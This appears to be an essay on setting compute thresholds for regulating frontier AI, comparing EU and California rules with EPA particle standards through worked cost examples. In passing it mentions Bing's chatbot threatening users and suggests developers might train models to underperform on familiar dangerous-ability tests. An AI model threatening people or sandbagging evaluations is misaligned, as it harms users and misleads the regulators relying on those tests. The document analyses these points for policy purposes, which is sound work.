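| | Fine-particle limit | EU compute level | California compute level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | CASAC | Scientific panel | State Department of Technology |
| Review due | Every five years | When necessary | Every year, the first by 1 January 2027 |
| Who can change the number | EPA's Administrator | European Commission | State legislature |
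| Aim of the number | Protect public health with an adequate margin of safety | Reflect the state of the art | Apply to models at the frontier of AI development |

The entries for Europe come from the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text of the AI Act as of 27 July 2026, with the level still at 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can amend the level by delegated act, so it can move faster than a legislature, but it has no deadline for deciding. California's yearly review is compulsory, as Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* shows, but the department only makes recommendations to the legislature, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. California and New York both use 10²⁶ operations, so a change in California alone would leave developers with two American levels.

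Europe and California both aim for their trigger levels to track the leading models, and neither ties its level to harm. Commentators on California's law disagree about whether its level will cover too many models or too few. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) predicts that a fixed level will cover more models over time, while the Reason Foundation warns that it will miss efficient new ones.

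EPA's timetable would be far too slow for AI. Its decisions on the annual particle standard in 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020 came six to nine years apart, despite the five-year rule. Even the early revision took two years and eight months, from June 2021 to February 2024. If efficiency tripled each year, the compute needed for a given AI ability would fall about 19-fold in that time. Heim and Koessler think regulators should check at least every couple of months whether a compute trigger level needs updating.

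American agencies can sometimes make rules quickly. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day waiting period for an October 2023 rule on selling advanced AI chips to China. Congress could also set deadlines or shorten the period for public comment. Congress would have to state clearly that the agency may change the trigger level, because since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. The Clean Air Act does this by leaving the level of the standard to "the judgment of the Administrator".

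### The argument for the lowest possible level

Some proposals come close to setting the trigger as low as possible, which may seem to follow if nobody knows a safe amount of compute. *Taking control* (2023) recommended that an international body prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, with a regulated tier below that. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 with about 20 times that much compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, finds that these proposals generally favour lower levels than existing laws and bills.

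The argument is flawed because a threshold for harm can exist even if no one knows where it is. Researchers have looked for deaths at low particle concentrations and found them. But hardly anyone has looked for harm from small AI models, so the lack of evidence that they are safe is not evidence that they do harm.

The argument also has no stopping point. The same reasoning that favors 10²³ over 10²⁵ also favors 10²⁰ over 10²³, and eventually every student who trains a model would have to report it. EPA doesn't set the lowest possible limit even for particles, where it has evidence of harm.

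A low trigger can still be sensible if the duties it imposes are cheap. Lowering the trigger from 10²⁵ to 10²³ FLOP would have covered about 291 more models as of mid-2025. Suppose a short notice costs $25,000 per model, including the regulator's time, and a full safety review costs $2 million. The extra models would cost about $7 million with notices and $582 million with reviews. A regulator could reasonably require the notices on a hunch, but would need some evidence that the reviews would find something before requiring them.

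Casper and colleagues make a version of this argument, calling the harm from a little mistaken paperwork "practically negligible" beside the large-scale risks of AI. That is fair for the registration rule they were discussing, but their list of 15 useful policies also includes independent risk assessments, which cost far more. They answer that leading developers have already promised to do much of this work, but most of the developers that a very low trigger would add did not make those promises.

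Staff also have to read the notices, and 324 models would mean nine for each member of the EU's 36-person enforcement team, if the team did nothing else. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a level below the leading models the most cautious choice but warns that it may create unnecessary burdens. If the notices go unread, such a level isn't the most cautious choice, because a dangerous model is harder to find among hundreds of harmless ones.

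### The argument for no level

Casper and colleagues quote several people who conclude from the same ignorance that no number is justified. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told Newsom in 2024 that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wants to keep the existing rules until researchers understand what risk AI adds beyond that of other computer systems. The benzene decision made this position law in American workplaces by requiring the regulator to show a significant risk before tightening a limit.

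The position is strongest against limits. A government that banned training above 10²⁵ FLOP would certainly stop useful models to prevent a harm it could not estimate. Casper and colleagues agree that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone rules about what developers may do. But they think it is a reason to adopt rules about how developers go about their work, such as registration and incident reports, because these rules produce the missing information.

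Newsom's decisions fit the distinction. He vetoed SB 1047, calling for rules based on "empirical evidence and science", but signed the lighter SB 53. According to the California Assembly, SB 53 sets no particular standard for managing catastrophic risks. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage those risks.

Without reporting rules, companies decide what outsiders learn. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in early 2023, and Casper and colleagues point out that the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Tests can provide evidence even without such rules. AISI has tested leading models in Britain, where no law sets a compute level, so a defender of the no-number position could ask governments to pay for more of these tests before setting a level.

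A more direct reply is that having no trigger is also a choice with drawbacks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends balancing the technology's benefits against its material risks, and a regulator can do that for a trigger without knowing where harm begins. The regulator needs a rough idea of how many dangerous models each level would miss and how many harmless ones it would burden.

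Suppose six existing models are dangerous. One took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, three took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, one took between 10²³ and 10²⁵, and one took less than 10²³. A full review costs $2 million, and each dangerous model that is not reviewed adds $100 million to society's expected losses. The table combines these invented figures with Epoch AI's mid-2025 counts.

| Trigger level (FLOP) | Models reviewed | Dangerous models missed | Expected losses ($ million) | Cost of reviews ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
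|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| 10²⁶ | 2 | 5 | 500 | 4 | 504 |
| 10²⁵ | 33 | 2 | 200 | 66 | 266 |
| 10²³ | 324 | 1 | 100 | 648 | 748 |

With these inputs, 10²⁵ is the best of the four choices, and it stays the best for any loss per missed model between about $21 million and $582 million. The regulator can therefore misjudge that loss by a wide margin and still choose well. But if each missed model added less than $4 million to expected losses, the cheapest policy would be to have no trigger level. Opponents can reasonably argue that the true figure is that low, but they would then be disputing an estimate and could no longer base their objection on the lack of a known safe level.

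### Harm that nobody can undo

Under its method, EPA can respond only after people have been harmed. This is grim but tolerable for particles, since each year's deaths are a small share of the total and cleaner air helps those still alive.

The EPA procedure would not work for a harm that comes all at once. If the first clear evidence that a model can help someone cause a pandemic is a pandemic, a trigger based on observed harm would be reached too late. A long run without accidents is also weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded. Some decisions about AI are also permanent. For example, a developer that publishes a model's parameters can't recall the copies.

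The ozone layer is a precedent for acting earlier. Scientists predicted damage to it before anyone detected any, and the prediction led people to check, according to the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, whom Casper and colleagues quote. A test for dangerous abilities can likewise reveal a hazard before it causes harm, so using hazard in place of harm is an advantage here. The timing of the duty also matters because a report due after release could not prevent a permanent mistake. Biden's order applied earlier, to training runs that companies were still planning.

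Even when the harm is irreversible, how low the trigger should be depends on the probability of disaster. Suppose the disaster would cost $1 trillion. If each dangerous model that escapes review adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of it, the expected loss is $100 million per model, and the best choice in the table is 10²⁵ FLOP. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 billion and the best choice is 10²³. If it is 1 in a million, the expected loss is $1 million and having no trigger is cheapest. Nobody can currently say which of these probabilities is closest, and the $1 trillion figure would be meaningless for a disaster that ended civilisation.

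A regulator facing that uncertainty can at least compare how easily it could correct each mistake. If a trigger is too low, some companies waste money until the regulator raises it, but if it is too high, the regulator may not get the chance to correct it. This favours starting low and raising the level as tests show which models are harmless. Heim and Koessler expect a precautionary compute level to rise over time for this reason, whereas EPA's particle limit has fallen.

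### A low reporting level and a higher review level

Two trigger levels might satisfy both sides. Developers above the lower level would send a short notice, and those above the higher one would undergo a full review. People who worry about unknown dangers would get information about many models, and people who want proof first would see heavy duties only where some evidence supported them.

In the invented example, suppose developers send a notice for each of the 324 models above 10²³ FLOP, at a cost of $25,000 per notice. The regulator reviews all 33 models above 10²⁵ and uses the notices to pick ten of the other 291 for review. The notices cost about $8 million and the 43 reviews cost $86 million. If the regulator has an even chance of picking the one dangerous model in the lower group, expected losses fall from $200 million to $150 million. The total is then $244 million, which is $22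 million less than the total for a single level at 10²⁵.

If the notices contain no useful information, the regulator would do no better than picking the ten models at random. It would then find the dangerous one about 3 per cent of the time, and the total would rise to $291 million, which is worse than with the single level. With these figures, the second level is worth having only if the notices raise the chance of finding the dangerous model to more than about 28 per cent.

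The EU's existing lower level would probably fail that test. The training-data summary it requires might reveal an unusual amount of material about viruses, but it doesn't require a test for dangerous abilities. The regulator would learn more from a short standard test. Once someone had built the test, ten runs for each additional model would be cheap if each cost $168, as GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run on Zero Energy did. Developers might train their models to do badly on a test they knew well, so the regulator would have to keep replacing it.

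The upper level can be defined by something other than compute. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic audit for frontier AI in general and a deeper one, with more access to private information, for the companies closest to the state of the art. They would also have an audit's findings expire automatically when an important assumption behind them stops being true. For example, a finding that a model can't break into networks might expire when its developer gives it new tools, even before the next yearly review.

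Companies may still fear that reporting will lead to limits. Casper and colleagues accept that this could happen, but say the reason would be that the reports had persuaded policymakers. This won't reassure a company that expects policymakers to overreact. It might be more reassured if duties could also end. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a way to end them that resembles EPA's rules for new chemicals, which require a company to get permission before making any substance that is not on the agency's list. A law could similarly apply its heaviest duties to models that regulators do not yet understand, and release each model once they do. The regulator would need a way to identify unfamiliar models before anyone has tested them, and the simplest one available is training compute.
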